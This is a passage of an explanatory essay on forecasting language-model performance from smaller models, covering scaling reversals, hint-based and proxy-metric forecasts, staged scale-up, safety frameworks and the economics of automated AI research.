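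The paper found similar splits in language models. The researchers randomly reset part of a pretrained model with 500 million parameters, then continued training it on text that included some MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10 percent of the text, some of the 80 runs scored near zero because the models hadn't relearned the required answer format, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. All runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored at about that level or better. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of loss on the questions. It did not appear in training loss, which is consistent with training loss being much easier to forecast than task scores.

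Nobody knows how often this happens when developers train large models from scratch, since hardly anyone can afford dozens of such runs. Even for small models, a developer needs about 84 seeds to measure a success rate of 30 percent with a standard error of 5 points.

Using more seeds doesn't remove every drop in accuracy either. On a counting task, accuracy averaged over 250 seeds fell as models grew within some size ranges, although the average among successful runs didn't. The paper calls this type of U-shaped average an artifact of the success probability. That is right as a description of how well successful models count, but a developer who trains the larger model once still has a lower chance of success.

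### Which reversals remain?

Tuning removes reversals that depend on one arbitrary choice of hyperparameters. The comparison between the two versions of DCLM is the clearest case, because the developer can settle it by finding the best learning rate for each version. Tuning also removes false crossings caused by a badly trained small model. It might smooth some of the irregular task trends that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, but nobody has retrained those models with better settings to check.

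More measurement settles many near-ties, such as those in *DataDecide*. It would probably also show that many of the smaller vision-language models' leads in Saxena and colleagues' tests were luck, though it could confirm some. More seeds would also distinguish a falling success rate from a single unlucky run.

Better tuning and less noisy measurement would not remove the reversal on CoQA, which came from changing the validation text. Better-trained models might shift the curves, but a model's loss would still depend on how closely the validation text resembles its training text.

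The reversal from repeated text is also much too large to be noise, although better tuning might shrink it. The U-shaped scores on tasks with a distractor could plausibly come from what the models learn, but chance may have contributed because so few model sizes were tested.

Better tuning sometimes reveals a difference that changes with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* compares transformer designs after fitting a separate training recipe to each one. A design that adds layers during training needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer to reach the same loss at $10^{20}$ operations, and 1.8 times less at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have missed this growing advantage because they didn't tune each design separately as it scaled. Tuning and repeating experiments at a single size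 can't show that an advantage grows with scale.

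## Can other methods forecast what simple curves miss?

Tuning a small model well and testing it repeatedly makes its score more precise. That doesn't help much when the score is close to zero, because even a precisely measured zero shows no trend. Several groups have therefore tried to get more information from small models than an ordinary test score provides.

### Fine-tuning models that can't yet do the task

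Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took models that scored near chance on a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. Accuracy still stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell to some threshold, but weaker models now reached that threshold. The more examples the researchers used, the further it moved. They describe this with two formulas:

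$$\text{Acc} = B + A\max\bigl(E(D) - L,\; 0\bigr), \qquad E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $E(D)$ is the threshold, and the other letters are fitted constants. To predict when models will be able to do the task without fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues set $D$ to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose the fit gives $k = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.8$. The threshold is then a loss of 2.67 after 6,000 examples, 2.44 after 600 and 2.21 after 60. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 can observe all three thresholds. For a prompt with six solved examples, the formula gives a threshold of 1.98, which none of the developer's models has reached.

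The formulas treat models with equal loss as equally able, which Lourie and colleagues assume only for models trained on the same data.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true ones, and many were much closer. In some cases, the models in the fit had used only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. But an error of 0.1 is large compared with the drop in loss from a fourfold increase in compute. In the invented ladder from the first section, four times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.07, and going from a loss of 2.35 to 2.25 takes about nine times the compute.

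The method predicts the threshold at which accuracy will start to improve. It can't predict a later decline, because accuracy in its formula is flat up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line.

### Showing small models part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of training the model for it. They give the model a hint and treat the amount of help, $H$, as a second variable alongside compute. The hint can be the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third type of hint, *logit mixing*, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

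With $c$ for the base-10 logarithm of training compute, their law is

$$\text{Acc}(c,H) = \max\bigl(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$F$ is a floor, the score of a model that can't do the task. $B$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of an S-curve. Under the law, help and compute are interchangeable, so a certain increase in $H$ raises accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

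The following invented scores show how the hints make a forecast possible. They follow the law with $F = 0.02$, $B = 0$ and $A = 1$.

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 2% | 4.5% | 72% |
| $10^{20}$ | 2% | 17.5% | 92% |

The first column shows no trend. To use the other two, the developer converts each score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. With half the solution, the log-odds are −3.05 and −1.55, so ten times the compute adds 1.5. Giving the whole solution instead of half adds 4, so giving none instead of half should subtract 4. The larger model without a hint should therefore have log-odds of −5.55, or 0.4 percent, which the floor hides. Three more tenfold increases in compute add 4.5 and give −1.05, so the forecast at $10^{23}$ operations without a hint is 26 percent.

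Van Adrichem and colleagues did this with the Delphi ladder on GSM8K. Without hints, the models scored at the floor until training reached $10^{22}$ operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7 percent. Using logit mixing and models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, they forecast the $10^{23}$ model's accuracy to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. Across all the model families and tests in the study, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard curve fitted to the scores without hints.

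When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the standard curve to the same Delphi models up to $10^{20}$ operations, its forecast was 13 points too low. It was 12 points too low when they included models up to $10^{22}$, but too high when they used only the three smallest models. The forecast can be too low or too high because scores near zero hardly constrain the curve. Suppose two models score 1.0 and 2.0 percent, and the second used ten times the compute. An S-curve from 0 to 100 percent through these points reaches 14 percent after three more tenfold increases. If the first model had scored 0.5 percent, the curve would reach 58 percent. Half a point is about one problem out of the 256 that van Adrichem and colleagues used. The worst case was the Qwen2.5 family on competition mathematics, where the curve through the two smallest models predicted almost 100 percent for the largest, which scored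 12 percent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The good result on Delphi depended on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over three random seeds at each size below the target. With only the original seed, the mean error of the logit-mixing forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

A hint is useful for forecasting only if it separates models that score the same without it. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered giving the model the right answer with probability $H$ and no hint otherwise. Accuracy is then $H + (1-H)\,\text{Acc}(c,0)$, which for a given $H$ depends only on the score without a hint. Two models that both score zero without hints therefore get equal scores at every hint level, so these hints can't help a forecast. Useful hints also usually require a correct written solution to every problem, which may be hard to get for the most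 difficult tests.

### Measuring how closely a model follows an expert

Written solutions can also be useful without appearing as hints. A model that can't solve a problem may still find each step of a correct solution fairly probable after reading the steps before it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed a solution through a model and calculate a weighted average over its tokens:

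$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

For example, $m_t$ can be 1 if the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable tokens and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_t$ can be how common that token is. Patel and colleagues combined ten such measures with eight weightings to get 80 *proxy metrics*. The expert in their experiments was another language model, but it could be a person, because the method uses only the text.

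They tested the metrics on the 25 data recipes from *DataDecide*. They used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to try to predict which recipes would give the highest average accuracy at 1 billion parameters. The best metric, the one in the example above, ranked more than 85 percent of pairs of recipes correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's training compute. Ranking the recipes equally well by the small models' test accuracy took more than a tenth of the target's compute.

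That is a factor of about 10,000, but the comparison is with a measure that works badly for tiny models. Magnusson and colleagues had already ranked much better with tiny models by using the probability of the right answer. A fairer comparison is with rBridge, an earlier method that also uses expert solutions but needs the expert model's probabilities as well as its text. The new metric did better than rBridge at almost every level of compute.

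Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that they selected among the 80 metrics after seeing the results, which probably makes the best one look better than it is. If every metric truly ranked 80 percent of pairs correctly, and the measured figures varied independently around that with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 80 would appear to rank about 87 percent correctly. Real metrics overlap a lot, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but measuring it would require testing the metrics on a new set of recipes.

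In another experiment, Patel and colleagues forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy later in its own training. They fitted power laws to the first 80,000 steps and predicted the model's scores on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Forecasts from the proxy metrics were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. But the proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, their forecast missed by 6.9 points, while the curve based on compute was almost exactly right.

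This method can't predict a change of direction during training either, because its power laws only rise or only fall. The ranking of recipes doesn't use a curve, so it could in principle favour the recipe that wins at large scale even while that recipe is less accurate at small scale. This would work only if the tiny models already showed the advantage. With repeated text they may not, because the harm found by Wang and Kanamori became clear only in larger models. The study doesn't report separately how well the metrics did on pairs of recipes that swap places as scale increases.

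### Learning from other training runs

A forecaster can also learn what training curves usually look like. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes NeuNeu, a neural network with 19.5 million parameters that predicts a range of likely future test scores for a language model. Its inputs are the scores so far, the compute between them, and the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. For instance, if a model scored 50 percent and then 60 percent one unit of compute later, NeuNeu might predict its score after five more units.

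The researchers trained the network on 144 runs from *DataDecide*, each with results on 66 tasks. They then had it predict the rest of each new run from the first 20 percent. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped logistic curves. Given two runs with different training configurations, the network correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves and 50 percent for guessing. The ranges it predicted were also fairly accurate, since a range meant to contain 80 percent of the scores contained 77.6 percent.

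The table gives average errors in percentage points on four tasks. "Scores only" is a version of the network that doesn't receive the token probabilities.

| Task | Predicting the task's usual score | Logistic curve | Network, scores only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

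According to the paper, about 90 percent of the improvement over logistic curves comes from using a network that reads earlier scores, and the rest comes from adding token probabilities. On BoolQ, where *DataDecide* shows no clear trend, even the full network does only somewhat better than always predicting the task's usual score.

The comparison with logistic curves is slightly uneven. The researchers gave the curves the true future loss, which is an advantage, but no scores from the run being forecast. They gave the network the first fifth of those scores, which indicated whether this particular model was doing better or worse than usual. Without a further comparison that shifts each logistic curve to match the same early scores, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the network's flexibility and how much from having data from the start of the run.

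The main practical limitation is that the method needs the start of the full-size run. If a training run costs 100 million dollars, the developer has already spent 20 million by the time the forecast is available. To choose between two configurations, the developer has to start both at full size. The method is therefore more useful for stopping a disappointing run than for using small models to decide which run to begin. Li and Liu's forecast for Marin's large run also needed the start of that run.

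NeuNeu can predict that a rising score will fall, because its design doesn't force its forecasts to keep rising. But it has to learn the signs of a fall from runs in which something similar happened, and all its training runs used models with at most 1 billion parameters. The paper shows that NeuNeu works on different models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and on tasks left out of its training, but doesn't report how well it did on scores that changed direction. The CommonsenseQA result doesn't test this, since scores on that task rose smoothly in the *DataDecide* runs.

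### Pooling public models

Developers who can't train a ladder can look at models that others have released. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 5,000 models and tested 2,000 more themselves. These models differ in their training data and in their *post-training*, the fine-tuning and similar steps that follow pretraining. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't try to predict an average score. They estimate a boundary that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should stay below:

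$$q(c) = y_0 + K\,\sigma(a + \beta c), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

Here $c$ is again the logarithm of compute, and $y_0$, $K$, $a$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. At $10^{24}$ operations the boundary is 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

To test the boundaries, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That is a wide margin when only 2 percent of models should exceed the boundary, since an error of 2 points could mean that 4 percent do, or none. Over all six tests, the S-curve boundary had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that didn't depend on compute.

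The check also involved no extrapolation to larger models, because Zhang and colleagues used only the range of compute that both periods covered. It tests whether the relationship between compute and score stays the same over time, and in mathematics it didn't. In a related fit that uses model size and date, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. A developer using the early boundary would have badly underestimated what later models of the same size could score.

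Because $\beta$ can't be negative, the boundary never falls as compute grows. Zhang and colleagues found that this constraint fits the best post-trained models fairly well. But among models that had only been pretrained, those with more compute quite often scored lower than those with less. The boundary doesn't show these declines because it follows the best models at each level of compute. It estimates what a developer could achieve with a very good recipe, but the developer's own next model may still score lower than the last.

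Public models can also supply one step of a forecast. For Delphi, Held used them to convert the loss on written GSM8K solutions into accuracy. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this with fewer Delphi models in the fit, the conversion worked well, but small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. They also point out that the method needs public models that are already better than the target, which a frontier developer won't have.

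### Which of these could predict a fall?

The methods differ in how far ahead they predict and in what they predict, so their errors aren't directly comparable. The distances below are measured in training compute.

| Method | Added information | Gap tested | Error | Can it predict a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Small models trained on the task | Up to 4 times | Within 0.1 in loss | No, accuracy can only start to rise |
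| Hints | Small models' scores with help | 1,000 times on Delphi | Under 3 points on GSM8K, median of 4.3 overall | No, one direction at every scale |
| Proxy metrics, ranking recipes | Small models' predictions on expert solutions | About 100,000 times | Under 15% of pairs wrong | Only if tiny models already favour the later winner |
| Proxy metrics, one training run | Early predictions on expert solutions | 18 times | 2.4 points | No, the curves have one direction |
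| NeuNeu | Other runs and the first 20% of this one | 5 times | 1.99 points | Possibly, if it has learned from similar runs |
| Public models | Scores of thousands of models | None | Coverage within 2 points on four of six tests | No, the boundary never falls |

The hinted law works well for forecasting emergence, but its formula rules out a later decline. Above the floor, accuracy changes with $c$ at the rate $(A-B)\,\beta_1\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$. Since $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is always positive, the slope has the same sign at every scale and hint level, and that sign is positive in a law that forecasts improvement. Replacing the S-curve with a broken neural scaling law would allow a decline, though the developer would still need data that show where it starts.

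The hinted scores could be more informative than the law fitted to them. Take the two smallest invented models from the negation example, which can recall 10 and 60 percent of the facts and handle the "not" correctly 10 percent of the time. Accuracy falls from 46 percent for the smaller model to 26 percent for the larger. Now suppose a hint explains the negation, so that both models handle it correctly 90 percent of the time. Their accuracies become 54 and 74 percent, so scores rise with size with the hint and fall without it. No single hinted law can fit both trends. A developer who plotted them separately would learn that the larger model can recall the facts but misinterprets the question, and that scores could recover if still larger models learn to handle negation. The plot wouldn't show at what size that happens. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't try their method on tasks of this type.

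Such a conflict would need checking with a second type of hint, because hints can also create false reversals. In one experiment with logit mixing, smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models were less confident in their predictions, so the stronger model's preferred token was chosen more often when the two disagreed. At one hint level, it was chosen in 51 percent of disagreements with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37 percent with the 7-billion-parameter model. Adjusting the stronger model's influence for each model's confidence removed most of the reversal.

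Slice-and-Sandwich remains the most direct attempt to forecast a turn, but it works best when the turn has already begun on some of the questions. When no extra measurement shows where a ranking will change, a developer can keep several candidates, as Wang and Kanamori did.

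## What follows for plans that rely on scaling?

Keeping several candidates until a later stage takes extra compute, so a developer has to decide which checks are worth running, based on how much harm a mistake would do. Choosing the worse of two recipes wastes money, but a safety forecast that predicts a change in the wrong direction could leave a company unprepared for a dangerous model. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how reliable small experiments are, because that affects how much limited compute would slow down automated research.

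### Staged scale-up

In *staged scale-up*, a developer increases the size of training runs in several steps and uses each step to test a forecast. The developer fits a curve to the smallest runs, then records the expected result of the next run and the largest acceptable error before starting it. If the error is within that limit, the developer adds the result to the fit and forecasts the next step. Otherwise, the developer looks for the cause before spending more.

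Marin publicly preregistered a forecast for Delphi's largest run. It also released the models it had held out at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, with several random seeds. Repeat runs like these help determine how large a miss is acceptable. If the loss varies by 0.005 from seed to seed, a miss of 0.004 is no reason to doubt the forecast.

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a later test on a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before the run, and the model achieved a lower loss. That is still a forecasting error. A gap of 0.2 percent, or less than 0.005, would hardly matter, but a large gap would mean that the scaling law didn't describe this run.

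Forecasts for *midtraining*, a stage after the main pretraining that uses more specialised text, can be checked in the same way. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a separate curve for each combination of text mixture and learning rate. It fits these curves to runs of up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations and uses the runs at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ only to check the forecasts. Readers can also remove the largest runs from a fit and see how much worse the forecasts become. Any developer with a scaling ladder can do this without new training runs, and a forecast that changes a lot when one run is removed doesn't deserve much trust.

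A turn can still lie beyond the last run that passed, and these checks don't show whether another option has overtaken the chosen recipe.

Frontier AI companies disclose less about their procedures. OpenAI writes that it tests improvements at scale, looks for bugs and for unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training, and uses the most successful ideas in a core training run.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, of which about 500 million went to the final training runs of released models. These runs probably made up a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

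A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked for others. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found only weak signs of it. Final runs took a larger share at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but most of the difference came from one family of video models, and Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

### What is a check worth?

Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that the better of two options at small scale is the worse one at full size. A check costs 2 units and catches half of all reversals, so it prevents a wrong choice with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. If a wrong choice costs 10 units, the check saves 1 unit on average, which is less than it costs. If a wrong choice costs 30 units, the check saves 3 and is worth buying. In general, a check pays if

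$$p\,d\,W > K$$

where $p$ is the probability of a reversal, $d$ the share of reversals that the check catches, $W$ the cost of a wrong choice and $K$ the cost of the check. With these numbers, $W$ has to exceed 20.

The developer can also choose the size of the check. Suppose the full-size run uses $10^{25}$ operations and costs 100 units, the existing proxies go up to $10^{21}$, and a reversal in the ranking, if there is one, is equally likely to happen within any tenfold increase in between. Training both options at $10^{23}$ then costs 2 units and detects half of the reversals, as before. The table compares this check with a smaller and a larger one.

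| Size of the two runs | Cost | Reversals caught | Net gain if a wrong choice costs 10 | Net gain if a wrong choice costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 0.2 | 25% | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| $10^{23}$ | 2 | 50% | −1 | +1 |
| $10^{24}$ | 20 | 75% | −18.5 | −15.5 |

The smallest check has the highest net gain in both columns, although it misses three quarters of the reversals. The check at $10^{23}$ overtakes it only if a wrong choice costs more than 36 units. A larger check becomes more attractive if the developer can release the intermediate models as products, because that recovers some of the cost.

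False alarms make checks less valuable. Suppose that in 5 percent of the cases without a reversal, noise makes the worse option look better at $10^{23}$, and the developer loses 30 units by switching to it. The average loss from these false alarms is $0.8 \times 0.05 \times 30 = 1.2$ units, which turns the net gain of 1 into a net loss of 0.2.

The probability of a reversal is also related to how much harm it does. Most of the wrong choices in *DataDecide* were probably between options that performed almost equally, so they did little harm, whereas repeating scarce text sixteen times instead of eight was a much worse mistake. A developer who can run only a few checks should therefore use them on choices such as repetition, where the options can differ widely at full size.

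### Why a safety property can get worse

A safety property can improve across small models and then get worse in larger ones because it usually depends on several things that change with size. For example, a model gives working help with a harmful request only if it complies and is able to do the task. In the invented numbers below, larger models refuse more often but are more capable.

| Model, smallest to largest | Goes along with the request | Able to do the task | Gives working help |
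|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 15% | 60% | 9.0% |

The rate of working help halves over the first three models and then more than doubles. It rises whenever ability grows by a larger factor than compliance shrinks. Even if compliance had halved again, to 10 percent, the fourth model would have given working help 6 percent of the time.

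A developer should therefore forecast ability and compliance separately. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that forecasts of downstream accuracy could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which dangerous capabilities appear. Compliance is harder to study with an ordinary scaling ladder, because refusal training comes after pretraining. The Delphi models, for instance, have had no instruction tuning or safety training, so they can't show whether such training works better or worse on larger models.

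Forecasts of ability also have to allow for the training that comes after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best fine-tuned models with similar compute on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but far below them on the hardest MATH problems and on following instructions. A developer who measured only pretrained models would badly underestimate how well the finished model could solve those problems or follow instructions.

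The choice of measure can also hide an increase in harm as models grow. Suppose a small model makes a harmful error in 10 percent of cases and each error does 1 unit of damage, while a larger model errs in 2 percent of cases but does 20 units of damage each time. The error rate falls by four fifths, but the average damage per case rises from 0.1 to 0.4 units.

### Safety trends measured in 2025 and 2026

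Held and colleagues measured several kinds of risky behaviour in models trained with $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. Risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not. One combined safety score would have hidden this difference. But the models were small, so the result doesn't show how either group of risks changes at frontier scale.

In Gumaan's experiment with agents, larger models were generally less prone than smaller ones to repeat a failed tool call after seeing it. A developer who assumed that large agents repeat failed calls as often as small ones might add a safeguard the large ones don't need.

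A proxy can also exaggerate a risk even when the model is the same size. Researchers often study how much private text a model memorizes in pretraining by fine-tuning a finished model on that text several times. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates the danger, because repeated training increases leakage, whereas a model typically forgets text it saw once, early in pretraining. A developer who relied on such an experiment might accept worse performance to prevent leakage that pretraining hardly causes.

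None of these cases shows a safety property improving with size across small models and then getting worse in a large one. The evidence that this can happen comes mainly from ordinary tasks, such as the negated questions in the Inverse Scaling Prize, and from the arithmetic of combining two trends.

### Forecasts and tests in a safety framework

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie stronger safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities. Under such a framework, a company can use forecasts to decide which safeguards to prepare, and tests of the actual model to decide whether to release it. A forecast that predicts the wrong direction of change then does most of its harm before the tests. If the company expects a dangerous capability to stay low and it rises instead, good tests should still catch it, but by then employees may already have used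 the model without the right protections. If the company expects a danger that never appears, it loses time and takes unnecessary precautions.

Developers whose framework relies on tests alone still have to extrapolate from one test to the next. Suppose a developer tests a series of models, each trained with four times the compute of the last, and considers a score of 40 percent on some dangerous task unacceptable without new safeguards. The latest model scores 20 percent. If scores follow an S-curve whose log-odds rise by 1.5 for every tenfold increase in compute, the next model will score 38 percent, just low enough to train it under the existing safeguards. If the curve steepens to 3 per tenfold increase, the next model will score 60 percent. The safety margin has to cover the worst plausible change between two tests. Testing more often makes that change smaller, as does monitoring for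 unsafe behaviour during training, which OpenAI describes.

Tests of the finished model can also fail, and the consequences are worse because there may be no later check before release. König and colleagues cite evidence that methods for estimating a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions break down for the best-performing models, which are the ones a safety team most needs to measure accurately.

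Wrongly predicting whether a safeguard will improve or get worse with scale is particularly dangerous if the developer tests it only on smaller models. A filter or refusal method that worked better with each increase in model size could work worse on the next model. Testing that model's capabilities wouldn't reveal the problem, so the developer has to test the safeguard on the model it is meant to protect.

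### Would small experiments speed up automated research?

Automated researchers could propose ideas quickly, but a laboratory would still need compute to find out which ones work. Suppose that each month they propose 1,000 ideas and the laboratory has 2,000 units of compute for testing. If each test takes 20 units, the laboratory can test only 100 ideas, and adding more automated researchers won't raise that number. If a small experiment using 0.2 units were enough to judge each idea, the laboratory could test all 1,000 and have 1,800 units left.

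Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour or compute. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, better AI increases research effort, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

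$$r \cdot u \cdot v > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Capability is measured by Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The variable $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and $v$ is the number of points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

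Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year. They set $v$ to 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the gains to sustain themselves, each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, one extra point eventually leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to another 0.34, and the gains die out. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the effect has been getting stronger.

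### Gains that grow with scale

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that speed may depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that found pretraining efficiency improving by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 8 and 98. Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies that don't separate model sizes, with estimates ranging from a factor of 3 a year for pretraining to 10 for the whole development process.

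The table shows how much one index point would have to raise research productivity under each estimate, if research effort still triples each year and $v$ stays at 6.5.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ | Required increase in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.00 | 15% |
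| 10 times (whole process) | 2.10 | 7% |

The estimated 9 percent is far too little in the first row but more than enough in the last. The value of $v$ is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues take it from the effect of training compute on the index, which assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If gains are larger at the frontier, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms can affect the index differently than training compute does.

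Automated research based on small experiments can miss gains that grow with scale, because an idea that helps only large models looks useless in a small one. The advantage of adding layers during training grew with compute, while the advantage of the newer optimizers over AdamW shrank. A laboratory that tested only small models would therefore undervalue adding layers and overvalue the newer optimizers.

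Cunningham and colleagues also describe how progress can stall when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training involves two necessary steps whose compute costs add up, so that overall efficiency $A$ depends on the efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$ of the steps:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If the two steps use equal resources at first and automated researchers make the second one ten times more efficient, total resource use falls to 55 percent of its original level, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. A hundredfold improvement raises it by a factor of 1.98, and improving the second step alone can never more than double it. Small experiments could produce this kind of short-lived spurt if they showed how to improve one step while improving the other required large runs.

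### The dispute over compute

Those who expect compute to remain a bottleneck can point to current spending. Cunningham and colleagues classify about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 as experimental, though their category includes more than ordinary experiments. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

There is also evidence that small experiments can replace some of the large ones. The smallest models Lourie and colleagues used for their scaling laws train in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so automated researchers could do the extensive tuning these models need. But the method covers changes to the model, not to the data.

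Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. This shows that a company can do a lot with less compute, but it's weak evidence about how to make new discoveries, because a company that follows others can learn from their experiments.

A test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that cheap experiments aren't enough either. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement now takes people about 16 hours of work, or 2,500 dollars. Six AI models tried to improve a highly optimized version with budgets of up to 10,000 dollars, which would pay for an improvement of about 4 percent by human researchers.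 AI agents have made only small contributions so far. Since experiments in this contest are cheap, a lack of good ideas or of skill in carrying them out probably held the agents back more than a lack of compute.

Measurements haven't settled how well labour can replace experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the one attempt they cite, by Whitfill and Wu, inconclusive. In a research note, METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not currently be much of a bottleneck. The survey wouldn't show whether that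 would still be true with a hundred times as many automated researchers.

### Trends across released models

Forecasts of AI progress often extend a trend across the best released models, which differs from predicting a large model's behavior from smaller ones. The released models come from different companies and differ in data, size and training methods. Companies also choose which models to release, so a disappointing run may never appear in the trend.

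Benchmarks saturate too quickly to show such a trend over many years, so researchers at Epoch AI developed a statistical method that stitches many of them together (*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, 2025). A simple method of this kind gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a positive slope $a_b$, and sets

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

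The method fits each benchmark with a curve that rises with ability, so if one score falls while the others rise, it treats the fall as an error in the fit. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.5 on nine benchmarks and fall by 0.5 on a tenth, the average still rises by 0.4. The index can therefore be smooth even when performance on a single task reverses, and its smoothness is little evidence about whether small models could have predicted the index or the reversal.

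The rate of progress on an index can also change. Epoch AI's report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier trend on those three measures would have been right about the direction but underestimated the progress.

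An index may also measure the wrong abilities for questions about automated research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. If AI gets much better at optimizing code but hardly improves elsewhere, a broad index could rise slowly while research speeds up. The index could also rise quickly because AI improves on benchmarks that have little to do with research.
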